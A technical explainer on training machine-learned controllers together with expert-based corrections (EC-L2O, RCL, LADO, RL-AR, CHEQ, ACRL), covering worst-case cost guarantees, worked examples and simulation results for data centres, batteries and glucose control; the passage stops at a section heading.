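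Two theorems describe what μ does. The first limits the average cost of the trained pair. With high probability, it is at most

AVG(best) + [μ/(1 − μ)]E[penalty of best] + [1/(1 − μ)](training error) + (terms for sample size and shift),

where "best" is the learner that minimises the expected two-part loss. At μ = 0.6 the two multipliers are 1.5 and 2.5. The last terms shrink with more training days and grow with the difference between the training days and the days after deployment.

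A similar limit applies to a standalone learner, but its training error is the gap between its corrected loss and the lowest corrected loss on the same data. Better standalone training may not close this gap, because it minimises a different objective.

The second theorem limits the *tail cost ratio*, which is the value that the pair's cost divided by the best plan's cost stays below on all but a small fraction of days. This limit has the same form as the limit on the competitive ratio, with ρ replaced by a "tail" error. One part of that error is (1 − μ)/μ times the average corrected cost. This part grows without limit as μ approaches zero, which formalizes the warning about μ = 0.

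The limit is probably too loose to use numerically. If the average corrected cost is 100 and μ is 0.6, that part alone is 67, and at θ = 0.5 the limit on the ratio is above 160. The theorem is more useful for showing which way μ shifts the tail.

### The data-centre results

Li and colleagues trained EC-L2O on the same 1,400 days as the standalone network and tested it on the same nine months. They tuned the settings on the month in between. The inputs had shifted noticeably by the test months. The network had only three layers of ten neurons, and each test day began with the last action of the day before. The comparisons include the two standalone pairs described earlier, in which a network trained alone passes its output to either the blending correction or the switching rule.

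In the charted results, EC-L2O had the lowest average cost, followed by the standalone uncorrected network. Both standalone pairs had much higher average costs. EC-L2O's worst-case ratio was far lower than the uncorrected network's and close to R-OBD's. The abstract states that EC-L2O has a lower ratio than the baselines, but at the default settings R-OBD's was somewhat lower. In the worst one percent of cases, EC-L2O had lower cost ratios than the uncorrected network and similar ratios to the two standalone pairs.

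Perhaps surprisingly, the corrected learner had a lower average cost than the uncorrected one. The standalone network had learned only from January and February data, and Li and colleagues attribute the result to the shift in the inputs, which affects the network but not the design of the expert. This explanation is plausible, and it means that part of EC-L2O's advantage over the bare network comes from having an expert at all.

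The comparison between the two corrected pairs is more relevant to in-loop training, but the pairs had different default values of θ. The standalone pair ran at θ = 0.3 and EC-L2O at θ = 0.5, with μ = 0.6. Some of the difference in average cost could therefore come from the extra trust at θ = 0.5.

In another chart, Li and colleagues show results for each method at several settings. They ran the standalone pair at trust levels θ from 0.2 to 5, and EC-L2O at θ = 0.4 and 0.5 with different values of μ. For a given average cost, EC-L2O had a lower worst-case ratio than any other method. The standalone pair could reach a low ratio, or approach the bare network's average cost at θ = 5, but it did not match EC-L2O on both. A difference in θ alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

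The one remaining difference is that EC-L2O trained with a penalty on prediction error, while the standalone network in the corrected pair trained only on average cost. A stricter test would give both learners the same penalty and the same θ, and change only whether the cost term uses the proposals or the executed actions. The evidence also comes from only one simulated site and one year of weather, although later work on batteries, covered in the next section, uses EC-L2O as a baseline.

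EC-L2O relies on the penalty to keep ρ small, but a penalty cannot guarantee this on a new day. *Online Smoothed Demand Management* (Lechowicz, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) restricts the network's output instead. The problem is how much electricity a data centre with a battery should buy as prices change. An online algorithm makes the purchases, and the network outputs curves that set how low the price must be before the algorithm buys more. A final layer adjusts the curves so that the algorithm provably stays within a chosen competitive ratio.

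Training passes gradients through both the final layer and the buying decisions, again by differentiating an optimisation problem. In simulations with a year of prices from four US grid regions, the learned curves did substantially better than the fixed ones designed for the worst case. The guarantee holds however badly the network has learned, but it was loose, because Lechowicz and colleagues usually allowed a ratio five times the best achievable one to leave room for learning.

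### Blending when the dynamics are unknown

All of this requires formulas for the costs and for the effects of an action. A doctor who adjusts a new patient's insulin has no exact formula for how the patient will respond. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) presents RL-AR, an algorithm for such cases. Its expert, called the safety regulariser, is a *model predictive controller*. At each step, it uses an approximate model of the system to plan at least 20 steps ahead within safety limits, then carries out the first action of the plan.

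The executed action is

β(s)·(expert's action) + (1 − β(s))·(learner's proposal),

so β is the weight on the *expert*, and a high β means little trust in the learner. A small separate network sets β according to the state s. Before the system starts to run, Tian and colleagues train this network to output at least 0.999 in every state. A proposal that differs from the expert's action by 10 units then moves the executed action by 0.01 at most.

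From then on, the algorithm adjusts β to increase the critic's estimate of the blended action's long-run value. If that estimate is higher for an action nearer to the learner's proposal, β falls in that state. β changes slowly because its learning rate is 60 times smaller than the learner's. Rarely visited states contribute little to the updates, so β should stay high there while the learner is still unreliable.

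Unlike the learner in EC-L2O, this one trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The system records each executed action and its reward, the critic learns from these records, and the learner moves its proposals towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. This update does not account for the blending. The critic even estimates what will happen after the current step as if the system will execute the learner's next proposal unchanged.

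The data come from corrected actions, but training pushes the learner toward the policy that would be best without correction. Langlois and Everitt found the same pattern in Q-learning. Only β is trained on the value of the blended action.

With a fixed β, this learner would be displaced in the same way as one trained alone. RL-AR avoids this by letting the correction fade. Tian and colleagues prove that if the learner converges to a unique best policy and the expert is not optimal, the best value of β is zero. Once the correction has faded, the learner has nothing to compensate for, so a policy trained to act alone is the right one.

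They also prove that updating β never lowers the expected return if the values are stored exactly in a table and are those of the blended policy. In their experiments, the improvement was not perfectly steady, which they attribute to using neural networks. Another possible cause is that the algorithm's critic estimates the value of the learner's own policy, whereas the proof uses the value of the blended policy.

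### Results for RL-AR

Tian and colleagues tested RL-AR in simulation on two versions of blood-glucose control, a chemical reactor, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. In each, the expert's model had the wrong parameters. The table shows the number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five runs. A failure means that the system crossed a safety limit. Residual policy learning, one of the comparisons, adds the learner's action to the expert's without scaling the expert's down.

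| Method | Glucose, insulin only | Glucose, two hormones | Chemical reactor | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual policy learning | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| SAC alone | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

After training, RL-AR's returns were clearly better than the expert's in all four tasks. They were about level with SAC's on the cart and pole and higher on the other three. Early in training, RL-AR's returns dropped below the expert's for a few episodes on the reactor and the cart and pole, but without a failure.

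The safety of training depends on the expert. Tian and colleagues varied two parameters of the simulated patient without changing the expert's model. Failures appeared only when both parameters were roughly three eighths of the model's values or less, and the expert's inaccurate model caused all of them. In the cases with the largest errors, β fell quickly, the learner took over, and the failures stopped. This is encouraging in simulation, but a real patient may not survive the failures that lead the system to rely less on the expert.

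They also compared the state-dependent β with a single value for all states on the first glucose task. Returns rose more steadily with the state-dependent β, and both versions of β reached zero after about the same number of steps.

Once the expert's weight reaches zero in familiar states, RL-AR leaves the operator with an uncorrected learner there. The β network may keep a high value in states it has rarely seen, but no theorem guarantees this, and training on common states can change its output elsewhere. RL-AR is a good way to get through training safely, but if the operators want the expert to keep its influence permanently, the learner has to learn how to work with the blend.

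### Telling the learner about the blend

Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, show what goes wrong when it does not. They also balanced a pole on a cart, but with a deliberately bad expert that always pushed left. The executed force was the average of the expert's and the learner's.

One learner was trained on records of the executed force, as in RL-AR. With the pole upright and still, the best force is zero, so this learner proposed zero. The blend then pushed the cart left and the pole fell. A second learner was trained on records of its own proposals and their results. It could learn that it had to push right, and it kept the pole up.

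In a second test, the learner's weight rose steadily from zero to one during training. The second learner failed as well, because the same proposal had different effects at different times and the learner could not tell why from its input. Only a third learner, which received the current weight as an extra input, succeeded. Adding this input is an easy precaution for an engineer who plans to change the trust parameter over time.

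The result from Cramer and colleagues suggests that RL-AR's way of training would be a poor choice with a weight that stays near one half. The tests do not show that RL-AR itself would fail in the same way, because its expert is competent and it sets β to suit the blend, whereas Cramer and colleagues fixed the weight or raised it on a schedule.

Cramer and colleagues' own algorithm, CHEQ, gives the learner the weight as an input and sets it by comparing several critics' estimates of a proposed action's value. When the estimates differ widely, the learner is probably in an unfamiliar situation, and CHEQ raises the expert's weight. They tested this on a simulated racing car, with a cautious expert that follows the centre of the track. A fixed weight of one half led to fewer crashes during training than the basic version of CHEQ, but to much slower driving. A version of CHEQ that made 20 updates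 per step, instead of one, left the track fewer than 20 times on average over the whole of training.

On ten tracks not used in training, the basic version completed 97 percent of its runs and the faster-learning version 95 percent. The expert completed all of its runs, but more slowly. In the eight failed runs, the critics disagreed and the algorithm handed control back to the expert, but the car was already in a position from which the expert could not recover.

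## Training through a projection onto allowed actions

Unlike blending, a projection can guarantee a fixed worst-case bound. Robustness-Constrained Learning (RCL; Li et al., 2023) guarantees that the total cost is at most 1 + λ times the expert's, where λ is the slack.

The expert runs in parallel, as if it controlled the equipment by itself. At each step the expert computes its action e and the network proposes p. The correction then executes the action x closest to p that satisfies

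(pair's cost so far, including x) + (reserve for x) ≤ (1 + λ)(expert's cost so far).

The condition applies at every step, not just at the end of the day. A pair that is over the limit at noon may never get back under it, because the expert may incur almost no cost for the rest of the day. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *Learning-Augmented Decentralized Online Convex Optimization in Networks* to prove that no weaker condition is sufficient.

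### Why the limit needs a reserve

Suppose the cost in each hour is ½(x − y)² for the mismatch between the cut x and the shortage y, plus half the squared change in the cut. The previous cut was 0, λ is 1, and the shortage in the first hour is 2. The expert cuts 1 unit at a cost of ½ + ½ = 1, so the pair's cost may be at most 2. The learner predicts that the shortage will last and proposes a cut of 2, which has no mismatch and a switching cost of 2, exactly the limit.

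In the second hour the shortage falls to 1. The expert stays where it is and incurs no cost, so the pair's limit is still 2. Even the pair's lowest-cost move, from 2 to 1.5, adds 0.25 to its total cost, so no available action keeps that total within the limit.

RCL avoids this dead end by setting aside enough money for a return to the expert. For this switching cost, the reserve is

(1 + 1/λ₀)(x − e)², where λ₀ = √(1 + λ) − 1.

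At λ = 1, a deviation of u from the expert's action in the first hour costs 1 + u² and requires a reserve of 3.41u², so u can be at most 0.48. The data centre therefore cuts 1.48 instead of 2. If the shortage then falls to 1, returning to the expert's action costs 0.11 and the total is 1.34, well within the limit.

| λ | Reserve per squared unit of deviation | Largest cut allowed in the first hour |
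|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.77 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 3.41 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 2.36 |

More slack helps the learner twice, because the limit rises and the reserve shrinks. At λ = 3 the proposal of 2 passes unchanged.

The reserve is larger than this example requires. By the inequality used in the proof, a reserve of ½(1 + 1/λ)(x − e)² would be enough when the switching cost depends only on the previous action. At λ = 1, this reserve is 1 per squared unit instead of 3.41, and the data centre could cut 1.71. Li and colleagues chose a form that also covers switching costs that depend on more than one previous action, and they leave other reserves as a question for later work.

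The correction needs a second reserve when information is delayed. If information about an hour's shortage arrives late, the correction cannot yet compute that hour's mismatch cost. It sets aside an upper limit on how much worse the pair's action could be than the expert's, and replaces that limit with the actual cost once the information arrives.

### Why the guarantee holds for any learner

The proof shows that the expert's action is always allowed. This is easy to see in the first hour, since the pair and the expert start from the same place and would incur the same cost.

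Suppose the condition held in the previous hour and the pair switches to the expert's action. The pair's mismatch cost then equals the expert's, and its reserve falls to zero. Its switching cost may be higher than the expert's because it starts from a different action, but the previous hour's reserve covers the difference. The condition therefore holds again, and the same argument applies to every later hour of the day. Since the reserve is never negative, the pair's total cost is at most 1 + λ times the expert's.

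This proof does not depend on the network, so a random network, or one that an attacker controls, has the same guarantee as a well-trained one. In-loop training can change the average cost and the worst cost that actually occurs, but the limit still holds.

The proof requires the cost functions to be convex and nonnegative. The correction requires the formula for the switching cost, a bound on the curvature of the mismatch cost, and the cost the expert would have incurred. The expert's cost is simple to calculate for a battery, because drivers charge their cars at the same times whoever controls the battery. It is much harder to calculate when the expert's actions would have led to different states and the dynamics are unknown.

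The guarantee also scales with the expert's competitive ratio. If that ratio is 3.7, as it is for R-OBD in the data-centre simulation, the pair's guaranteed ratio is 7.4 at λ = 1 and 22.2 at λ = 5.

How far can the learner move from the expert? Li and colleagues prove that the correction always allows a squared deviation of at least

2(√(1 + λ) − 1)²/(β + (1 + L)²)

times the expert's cost in the current hour. Here β is the curvature limit for the mismatch cost, and L measures how strongly the previous action affects the switching cost. Both are 1 in the example. The learner therefore has most freedom when the expert is doing badly. If the expert has had no costs so far, the pair has to copy it, even when the learner's proposals are perfect.

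This also explains why the expert has to incur some minimum switching cost every hour for RCL to match perfect advice and still keep a finite worst case. That minimum keeps the allowance growing. But the slack may have to be very large. With the example's cost function, actions that range over 2 units and an expert that moves by at least 1 unit every hour, the condition requires λ ≈ 29. The pair could then cost 30 times as much as the expert, a limit too loose to be useful to most operators.

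### How gradients pass through the projection

In-loop training again differentiates through an optimisation step, this time a constrained one. Li and colleagues do this using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a solution of the constrained problem must satisfy. The gradient depends on whether the projection is active.

When the projection is inactive, the equipment carries out the proposal unchanged. A small change in the proposal changes the executed action by the same amount, and the pair's earlier spending has no effect. If the projection stays inactive all day, in-loop and standalone training compute the same gradient.

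When the projection changes the proposal and the action is a single number, the executed action is at the edge of the allowed range. Proposals of 1.6, 2 and 10 in the example all give a cut of 1.48, so the gradient with respect to the proposal is zero. This is the action aliasing described earlier. But the edge depends on what the pair has already spent. If it had spent 0.1 more, the largest allowed cut would be about 0.02 lower. The controller can therefore learn that an expensive deviation in the morning leaves less room in the afternoon, although it gets no direct information about how to adjust the proposal that was replaced.

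If the action has several components, the projection removes only the part of the gradient that points straight out of the allowed set. Training can still move the executed action along the boundary, so a learner could correct how the two machines share power.

The projection has no well-defined gradient when a proposal lies exactly on the boundary. Li and colleagues use an approximate gradient there, as is usual at the kink in a ReLU, a common neural network component.

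The written formula for RCL accounts for how the current proposal and the pair's cost so far affect the executed action. It has no term for the direct effect of the previous executed action, which also affects the allowed range through the switching cost. An engineer who implements RCL should probably add that term or use software that differentiates the whole problem.

RCL's network receives the context and its own previous *proposal*, whereas EC-L2O's network receives the previous executed action. Corrections therefore cannot give RCL's network unfamiliar inputs, which removes one source of loss for a standalone learner. But the network has no direct information about how much of the allowance remains, so it has to learn from the contexts alone when to deviate and when to wait.

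Some projection layers of this general kind do not use a limit relative to an expert. In *A novel differentiable predictive control (DPC) approach for safe and optimal EV*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the KKT conditions to derive a layer that makes a neural controller for electric-car batteries satisfy equality constraints.

### The battery experiment

Li and colleagues tested RCL in a simulation of charging stations for electric cars, where a battery protects the grid from sudden demand. Each hour, the controller charges or discharges the battery. The cost is the squared distance of the charge level from a target, plus ten times the squared amount charged or discharged.

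This problem fits into RCL if the action is defined as the total energy charged since the start of the day, and the context as the total that would have put the battery exactly on target. The amount charged in an hour is then the change in the action, so its penalty becomes a switching cost. After rescaling, the cost function is the same as in the data-centre simulation, and the expert is again R-OBD.

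The demand data came from 2019 records of ElaadNL, a Dutch charging company. Li and colleagues trained on January and February, tuned the settings on March and April, and tested on May and June. Each instance lasted 24 hours. Both learners were recurrent networks with two hidden layers of eight neurons, and they started from the same weights. Standalone training took about one minute on a laptop, and in-loop training took about two.

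The table gives the average cost relative to the best plan's, and the worst ratio on any test instance.

| λ | Average, standalone | Average, in-loop | Worst ratio, standalone | Worst ratio, in-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.478 | 1.470 | 2.21 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 1.243 | 1.114 | 2.42 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.086 | 1.053 | 2.42 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 1.074 | 1.044 | 3.03 | 1.30 |

For comparison, the uncorrected network had an average of 1.067 and a worst ratio of 3.26. R-OBD had 1.605 and 1.73.

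At λ = 1, in-loop training cut the excess over the best plan from 24 percent to 11 percent. The worst ratio, 1.29, was also lower than R-OBD's, because the network did well on some of the days hardest for R-OBD. EC-L2O, which Li and colleagues tuned for the lowest average cost within a limit on its worst ratio, had an average of 1.173 and a worst ratio of 2.06.

This is a cleaner test of in-loop training than the data-centre experiment because only the cost used in training differs. The slack, expert, network and initial weights are all the same. In the data-centre experiment, the two corrected learners differed in their default trust parameter and in whether training penalised prediction error.

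The worst ratios are less reliable than the averages. The 24-hour windows start one hour apart, so a single bad evening can appear in many instances, and two months contain only 61 separate days. Li and colleagues also don't report how much the results vary with different initial weights. The gap of 0.129 in the average at λ = 1 is probably too large to be due to chance in the initial weights, but the gap of 0.008 at λ = 0.6 could be.

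### How the slack changes the gain

The check described earlier, made before retraining, compared the standalone learner's cost with and without the correction. Here are the same differences for the battery, next to the cost reduction from in-loop training.

| λ | Average cost added by correcting the standalone network | Average cost saved by in-loop training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.411 | 0.008 |
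| 1 | 0.176 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.030 |

At λ = 0.6 the correction causes a large loss, and retraining recovers only 2 percent of it. Most of this loss may be unavoidable whatever the controller proposes, as the large loss was under the cap on a single action. A tight limit may also make training harder, because an active projection on a single number blocks the gradient from reaching the current proposal. The experiment cannot separate these two causes.

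At λ = 1, the projection allows enough deviation for its timing to matter, but not every deviation the network outputs. In-loop training recovers 73 percent of the loss.

The results at λ = 3 and 5 are more surprising, because in-loop training saved more than the correction had added. This would be impossible if the standalone network were the best uncorrected policy and the network were able to represent the corrected policy. Evidently at least one of these conditions fails for a network this small.

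Li and colleagues attribute the low cost at λ = 5 to the expert correcting the network's poor decisions on a few days. That can only be part of the explanation, because the standalone pair at λ = 5 has the same expert and the same slack, yet it costs slightly more than the uncorrected network. The benefit appeared only when the network had trained with the expert in place.

λ limits how much the pair may cost relative to the expert, and the actual cost can be far below that limit. At λ = 5 the pair may cost six times as much as the expert, but on average it cost 35 percent less. The slack mostly gives the learner more freedom to choose its actions. An operator who picks λ by average cost alone would choose 5 here and accept a guaranteed ratio of about 22. Li and colleagues suggest tuning λ on held-out days subject to a requirement on the worst case, so the operator should set that requirement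 before tuning.

The choice of expert also affects both the average cost and the worst ratio. Li and colleagues replaced R-OBD with a simple rule that minimises the mismatch cost each hour and ignores the switching cost. At λ = 1, the in-loop pair's average cost fell from 1.114 to 1.052, while its worst ratio rose from 1.29 to 1.60. That reduction in average cost is about half the gain from in-loop training, and it came from a less robust expert.

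### Delayed information

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a one-hour delay, so the controller had to act before it knew the current context. The expert was a version of R-OBD for delayed information. At λ = 1, the in-loop pair's average was 1.359, against 1.369 for the standalone pair. The gain was about 1 percent or less at every setting of the slack.

The correction left loss to recover, raising the standalone network's average from 1.279 to 1.369, but in-loop training reversed only about a tenth of that increase. The second reserve probably explains some of this, since it leaves less room around the expert's action. A network without information about the current context is also poorly equipped to deviate only when the benefit outweighs the harm.

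The worst ratios support the same conclusion. At λ = 0.6 and λ = 1, they were identical for the two pairs to four decimal places (2.4832 at λ = 1), which suggests that the limit almost entirely determined the executed actions on the worst day. The correction was still very useful, since the worst ratio was 8.42 for the uncorrected network and 4.76 for the expert.

### The stress test

The test months in the main experiment resembled the training months. To see what happens when they differ, Li and colleagues added random noise to 5, 10 or 20 percent of the test samples, with a standard deviation of 0.06, 0.08 or 0.1 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1. They kept λ at 1 and did not retrain either network. The table shows the results at the highest noise level.

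| Share of samples with noise | Average, standalone | Average, in-loop | Worst ratio, standalone | Worst ratio, in-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.243 | 1.114 | 2.42 | 1.29 |
| 5% | 1.246 | 1.156 | 2.42 | 3.22 |
| 10% | 1.248 | 1.190 | 2.42 | 3.27 |
| 20% | 1.247 | 1.270 | 2.42 | 3.17 |

On average, the in-loop pair did better in eight of the nine noisy settings. The exception was the setting where 20 percent of samples had the highest noise level. By interpolation, the two pairs would perform equally well when about 17 percent of samples have that much noise, which Li and colleagues consider very rare in practice.

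The worst ratio is a bigger concern, because the in-loop pair's was higher than the standalone pair's in all nine settings. Contaminating only 5 percent of samples raised it from roughly half the standalone pair's ratio to well above it. Li and colleagues write that both pairs' ratios rise with the noise, but their figures for the standalone pair stay at 2.4209 throughout, presumably because its worst day was a clean one that no contaminated day surpassed.

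None of this breaks the guarantee. R-OBD's worst ratio in these tests was 1.73, and twice that is 3.46, so a ratio of 3.27 is permitted. The guarantee is the same for both pairs, and their worst cases differ because of what the networks learned.

At 20 percent and the highest noise level, the in-loop pair's average rose by 0.155, while the standalone network's rose by only 0.066, even without an expert to correct it. The in-loop network's proposals therefore seem to have become much worse, likely because its training counted only executed actions. Whenever the projection was active, a moderate proposal and an extreme one led to the same action, so training did little to favor the moderate one. Noise changes the costs, and with them the allowed range, so the correction may trim an extreme proposal much less than before, or not at all.

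The network can also mistime its deviations. If it has learned to save its allowance for a typical evening peak, it will save the allowance for the wrong hour when the peak moves, as in the earlier example of a future that rarely occurs.

RCL trains without EC-L2O's penalty on prediction error, and adding that penalty would be a natural next experiment. Li and colleagues also mention adding adversarial samples to the training data, which would train the in-loop network on unusual days, but the stress test did not include a network trained this way.

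The theory is of limited help here. RCL's average cost is bounded by the smaller of two quantities. The first is 1 + λ times the expert's average cost, and this bound holds for any set of days. The second is the corrected cost on the training data plus a term that shrinks as the data grow, but this bound is proven only for new days drawn from the same distribution as the training days.

Li and colleagues also argue that the projection never increases the amount of data the network needs, because projecting two points onto a convex set cannot move them further apart. This holds when both points are projected onto the same set, but in RCL, if two networks act differently at earlier steps, their later actions are projected onto different sets. The argument is therefore secure only for the first step.

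### Batteries that decide separately

In their 2024 work on networks, Li and colleagues extend the projection to several batteries, each with a controller that chooses its charge level. Differences between the levels of connected batteries add to the total cost. Each controller sees its neighbours' actions only one step later, so none can check the total cost before it acts.

The method, called LADO, gives each battery its own limit. Two neighbours split the cost of their connection in proportion to their squared deviations from the expert, so if one deviates by 3 units and the other by 1, their shares are 90 and 10 percent. Each battery also holds a reserve that grows with its number of neighbours, since every neighbour adds uncertainty. If every battery stays within its limit, the whole network costs at most 1 + λ times as much as the expert.

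Li and colleagues simulated three connected batteries at a data centre, using weather data and workload records from Microsoft Azure. The average cost was 88.1 for the best plan, 108.1 for the uncorrected network and 134.6 for the expert.

| λ | Average, standalone | Average, in-loop | Worst ratio, standalone | Worst ratio, in-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 115.2 | 113.8 | 1.84 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 109.6 | 107.0 | 2.17 | 1.97 |
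| 1 | 108.1 | 105.3 | 2.54 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 107.9 | 105.1 | 3.62 | 3.03 |

In-loop training helped at every setting, but only by 1 to 3 percent. The gain was again smallest under the tightest limit, and it levelled off as the slack grew rather than peaking at λ = 1 as it had in the charging-station experiment. Measured against the best plan, the saving at λ = 1 is about 3 percentage points, close to the charging-station results at λ = 3 and 5. The 13 points saved at λ = 1 in the charging-station experiment look more like a favourable case than a typical one.

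At λ = 1 the correction added almost nothing to the standalone network's average cost, yet in-loop training still saved 2.8 units. A fixed mixture of 90 percent network and 10 percent expert, without retraining, had an average cost of 106.0, so giving the expert a small weight was enough to improve on the network alone. However, the mixture's worst ratio was 4.59. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed mixture that gives the network some weight has no finite worst case. The in-loop pair at λ = 1 had a slightly lower average cost than the mixture and a worst ratio of 2.45.

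## Reinforcement learning under a projection when the dynamics are unknown

RCL can enforce its limit because it can calculate what the expert would have spent. This calculation is much harder for a data centre that postpones computing jobs than for a battery. Jobs the expert would have finished at noon may still be waiting at one o'clock, and nobody knows exactly how many customers would have withdrawn their jobs or how fast the servers would have processed the rest.

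Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, extend the projection to systems like this. Their algorithm, ACRL, separates two quantities that RCL treats as one. The learner maximises a *reward*, such as revenue minus a penalty for carbon emissions, and the correction limits a *cost*, such as the delay to customers' jobs. After every round h of every episode, the cost so far must satisfy

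Jₕ ≤ (1 + λ)Jₕ† + hb,

where Jₕ† is what the expert would have spent by then under the same random events, λ is the slack, and b is a fixed allowance per round.

A limit of this kind is an *anytime constraint*. Most constrained reinforcement learning limits the expected cost, so good episodes can offset a terrible one. A fixed budget for the whole episode is also weaker than an anytime constraint because, as *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) explains, a policy can exceed the limit early, make up for it later and still meet the total. An anytime constraint rules out both kinds of offsetting, even in the first training episode, when the learner has almost no data.

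### Replacing the expert's cost with a budget on deviation

Suppose the learner leaves more jobs waiting at noon than the expert would have. From then on, the real queue differs from the one the expert would have had, and the controller can observe only the real one. It can still compute what the expert would do with the real queue, but not Jₕ†, which depends on the queue the expert would have had.

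Yang and colleagues therefore limit how far apart the two costs can be. They assume that the engineers know three *Lipschitz constants*, which are upper limits on how strongly one quantity responds to another:

- L_c, the most that a round's cost can change per unit change in the state or the action;
- L_f, the most that the next state can change per unit change in the present state or action;
- L_π, the most that the expert's action can change per unit change in the state.

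Yang and colleagues also assume that the engineers know how quickly the effect of a disturbance fades when the expert is in control. If the expert runs from two states one unit apart, the resulting states are at most p(k) apart after k rounds. They call this the *telescoping property*. An expert that works through a backlog usually has it, because an extra job in the queue today makes little difference to the queue next week.

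Let dⱼ be the distance between the action executed in round j and the expert's action *in the same real state*. One unit of this deviation changes the cost of round j by at most L_c. It moves the next state by at most L_f, and if the expert acts from then on, the states are at most L_f·p(k − 1) apart k rounds after the deviation. A gap between the states affects the cost directly and also through the expert's response, so the cost in that later round changes by at most

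L_c(1 + L_π)L_f·p(k − 1).

The sum of these effects from round j to the end of the episode is a weight Γⱼ, the most that one unit of deviation in round j can add to the total cost. Engineers can calculate every weight before the system runs.

If the expert always spends at least ε per round, the anytime constraint holds whenever

Γ₁d₁ + … + Γₕdₕ ≤ h(λε + b)

in every round. The unobservable limit on cost has become a budget on deviation, and the controller can measure everything in it. (Lipschitz constants have a similar role in *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024), where they limit how much safety a policy can lose by moving away from a conservative one.)

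### The decision rule, round by round

At the start of round h, the controller computes an allowance Dₕ. It then projects the learner's proposal onto the actions for which Γₕdₕ ≤ Dₕ, executes the result and observes the cost. The first allowance is D₁ = λε + b. Later ones are

Dₕ = λε + b + max(Dₕ₋₁ − Γₕ₋₁dₕ₋₁, Sₕ₋₁).

The first term in the maximum is what remains of the previous allowance. The second, S, is a surplus calculated from the costs observed so far. If the cost was high and the deviations were too small to explain it, the expert must also have had a high cost, which raises the limit.

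The numbers in this example are invented. A data centre starts each hour with a queue of jobs and processes some of them. The cost is 1 plus the number of units of work left over, so ε = 1. The expert processes half the queue, so a disturbance halves every hour. The learner predicts cleaner power in the third hour, so its actions would postpone work until then. Set λ, b and all three Lipschitz constants to 1. One unit of deviation in the first hour can then add at most 1 to that hour's cost, 2 to the next and 1 to the third, so Γ₁ = 4. By the same calculation, Γ₂ = 3 and Γ₃ = 1.

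| Hour | Queue | Expert would process | Learner proposes | Allowance D | Largest deviation, D/Γ | Executed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 1 |

In **hour 1**, the allowance is 1 + 1 = 2, so the data centre can deviate by at most 2/4 = 0.5 units. The projection raises the proposal from 2 to 3.5, which uses up the allowance and leaves 4.5 units in the queue.

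**Hour 2.** Nothing carries over. The first hour's cost was 5.5, and a deviation of 0.5 can have added at most 0.5 to it, so the expert's cost must have been at least 5. Doubling that gives 10. Subtracting the actual cost of 5.5, and 1.5 for what the deviation may still add in later hours, leaves a surplus of 3. With the new 2 units, the allowance is 5. The proposal of 3 is one unit below the expert's action and passes unchanged.

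**Hour 3.** The second hour's cost was 6. The two deviations account for at most 2 of that, so the expert spent at least 4 in that hour and at least 9 so far. Twice 9 is 18, and subtracting the 11.5 spent and 2.5 for later effects leaves a surplus of 4, which is more than the 2 units carried over from hour 2. The allowance is therefore 2 + 4 = 6, and the learner can clear the whole queue.

We can check the result because we know this invented system fully. The expert's own queue would have led to costs of 5, 4.75 and 4.375, so the limits on the total cost were 11, 21.5 and 31.25. The corrected learner's total costs were 5.5, 11.5 and 12.5, all within the limits.

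As in RCL, the guarantee holds for any learner, because the allowance never falls below λε + b and so the expert's action is always available.

The rule is cautious, however. The first proposal, to process only 2 units, would have added 2 to the cost of the first hour and at most 1.5 over the next two if the expert had then taken over. The limit left room for 6 in the first hour alone. The projection blocked the proposal because the rule had to be based on an expert cost of only 1 in that hour and a possible cost of 4 per unit of deviation, when the true figure is 1.75 per unit. The surplus is also smaller than necessary because the formula leaves out b for completed rounds. Including it would raise the second allowance from 5 to 6, and the proof would still hold.

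The weights also affect timing. A unit of deviation uses four times as much of the allowance in the first hour as in the third, because it has more time to cause costs. The learner therefore has a reason to wait before deviating, even if every hour offers the same reward. A policy trained without the correction cannot learn this.

### Training in the corrected system

Yang and colleagues treat the data centre and the projection as one system. Its state includes the data centre's state, the current allowance, and the past costs and deviations. Its action is the learner's proposal before projection, and its reward is the reward from the projected action. The learner can therefore plan how to use the allowance, as in the two-step budget example. Unlike RCL's network, it receives the remaining allowance as input.

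Part of this new system is already known, since the formula for D determines how the allowance changes. The learner needs a model only of how the real state changes. In each episode, ACRL

1. keeps a set of models that fit the data so far, and picks the one that predicts the highest reward;
2. works backwards from the last round, calculating the value of each proposal as the reward after projection plus the expected value of the next state;
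3. proposes the action with the highest value in each round, projects it and records what happens;
4. refits the model and narrows the set.

Picking the most favourable model is a standard way to encourage exploration. The learner earns a high reward if the model is right, and otherwise collects data that helps rule it out. An overoptimistic model could normally lead to harmful actions, but here the projection limits the damage while the learner collects that data.

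The second step avoids the problem Langlois and Everitt found in Q-learning, where the update assumes the system will execute the next action unchanged. In ACRL, the value of the next state already accounts for future projections.

The full state includes the history, so it grows every round. Yang and colleagues suggest compressing it into a few features, or treating the state as only partly visible to the learner. In their experiments they train a small policy network and update it every 50 episodes, so the theory below describes a more idealised algorithm than the one they tested.

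### The price of the constraint and the price of learning

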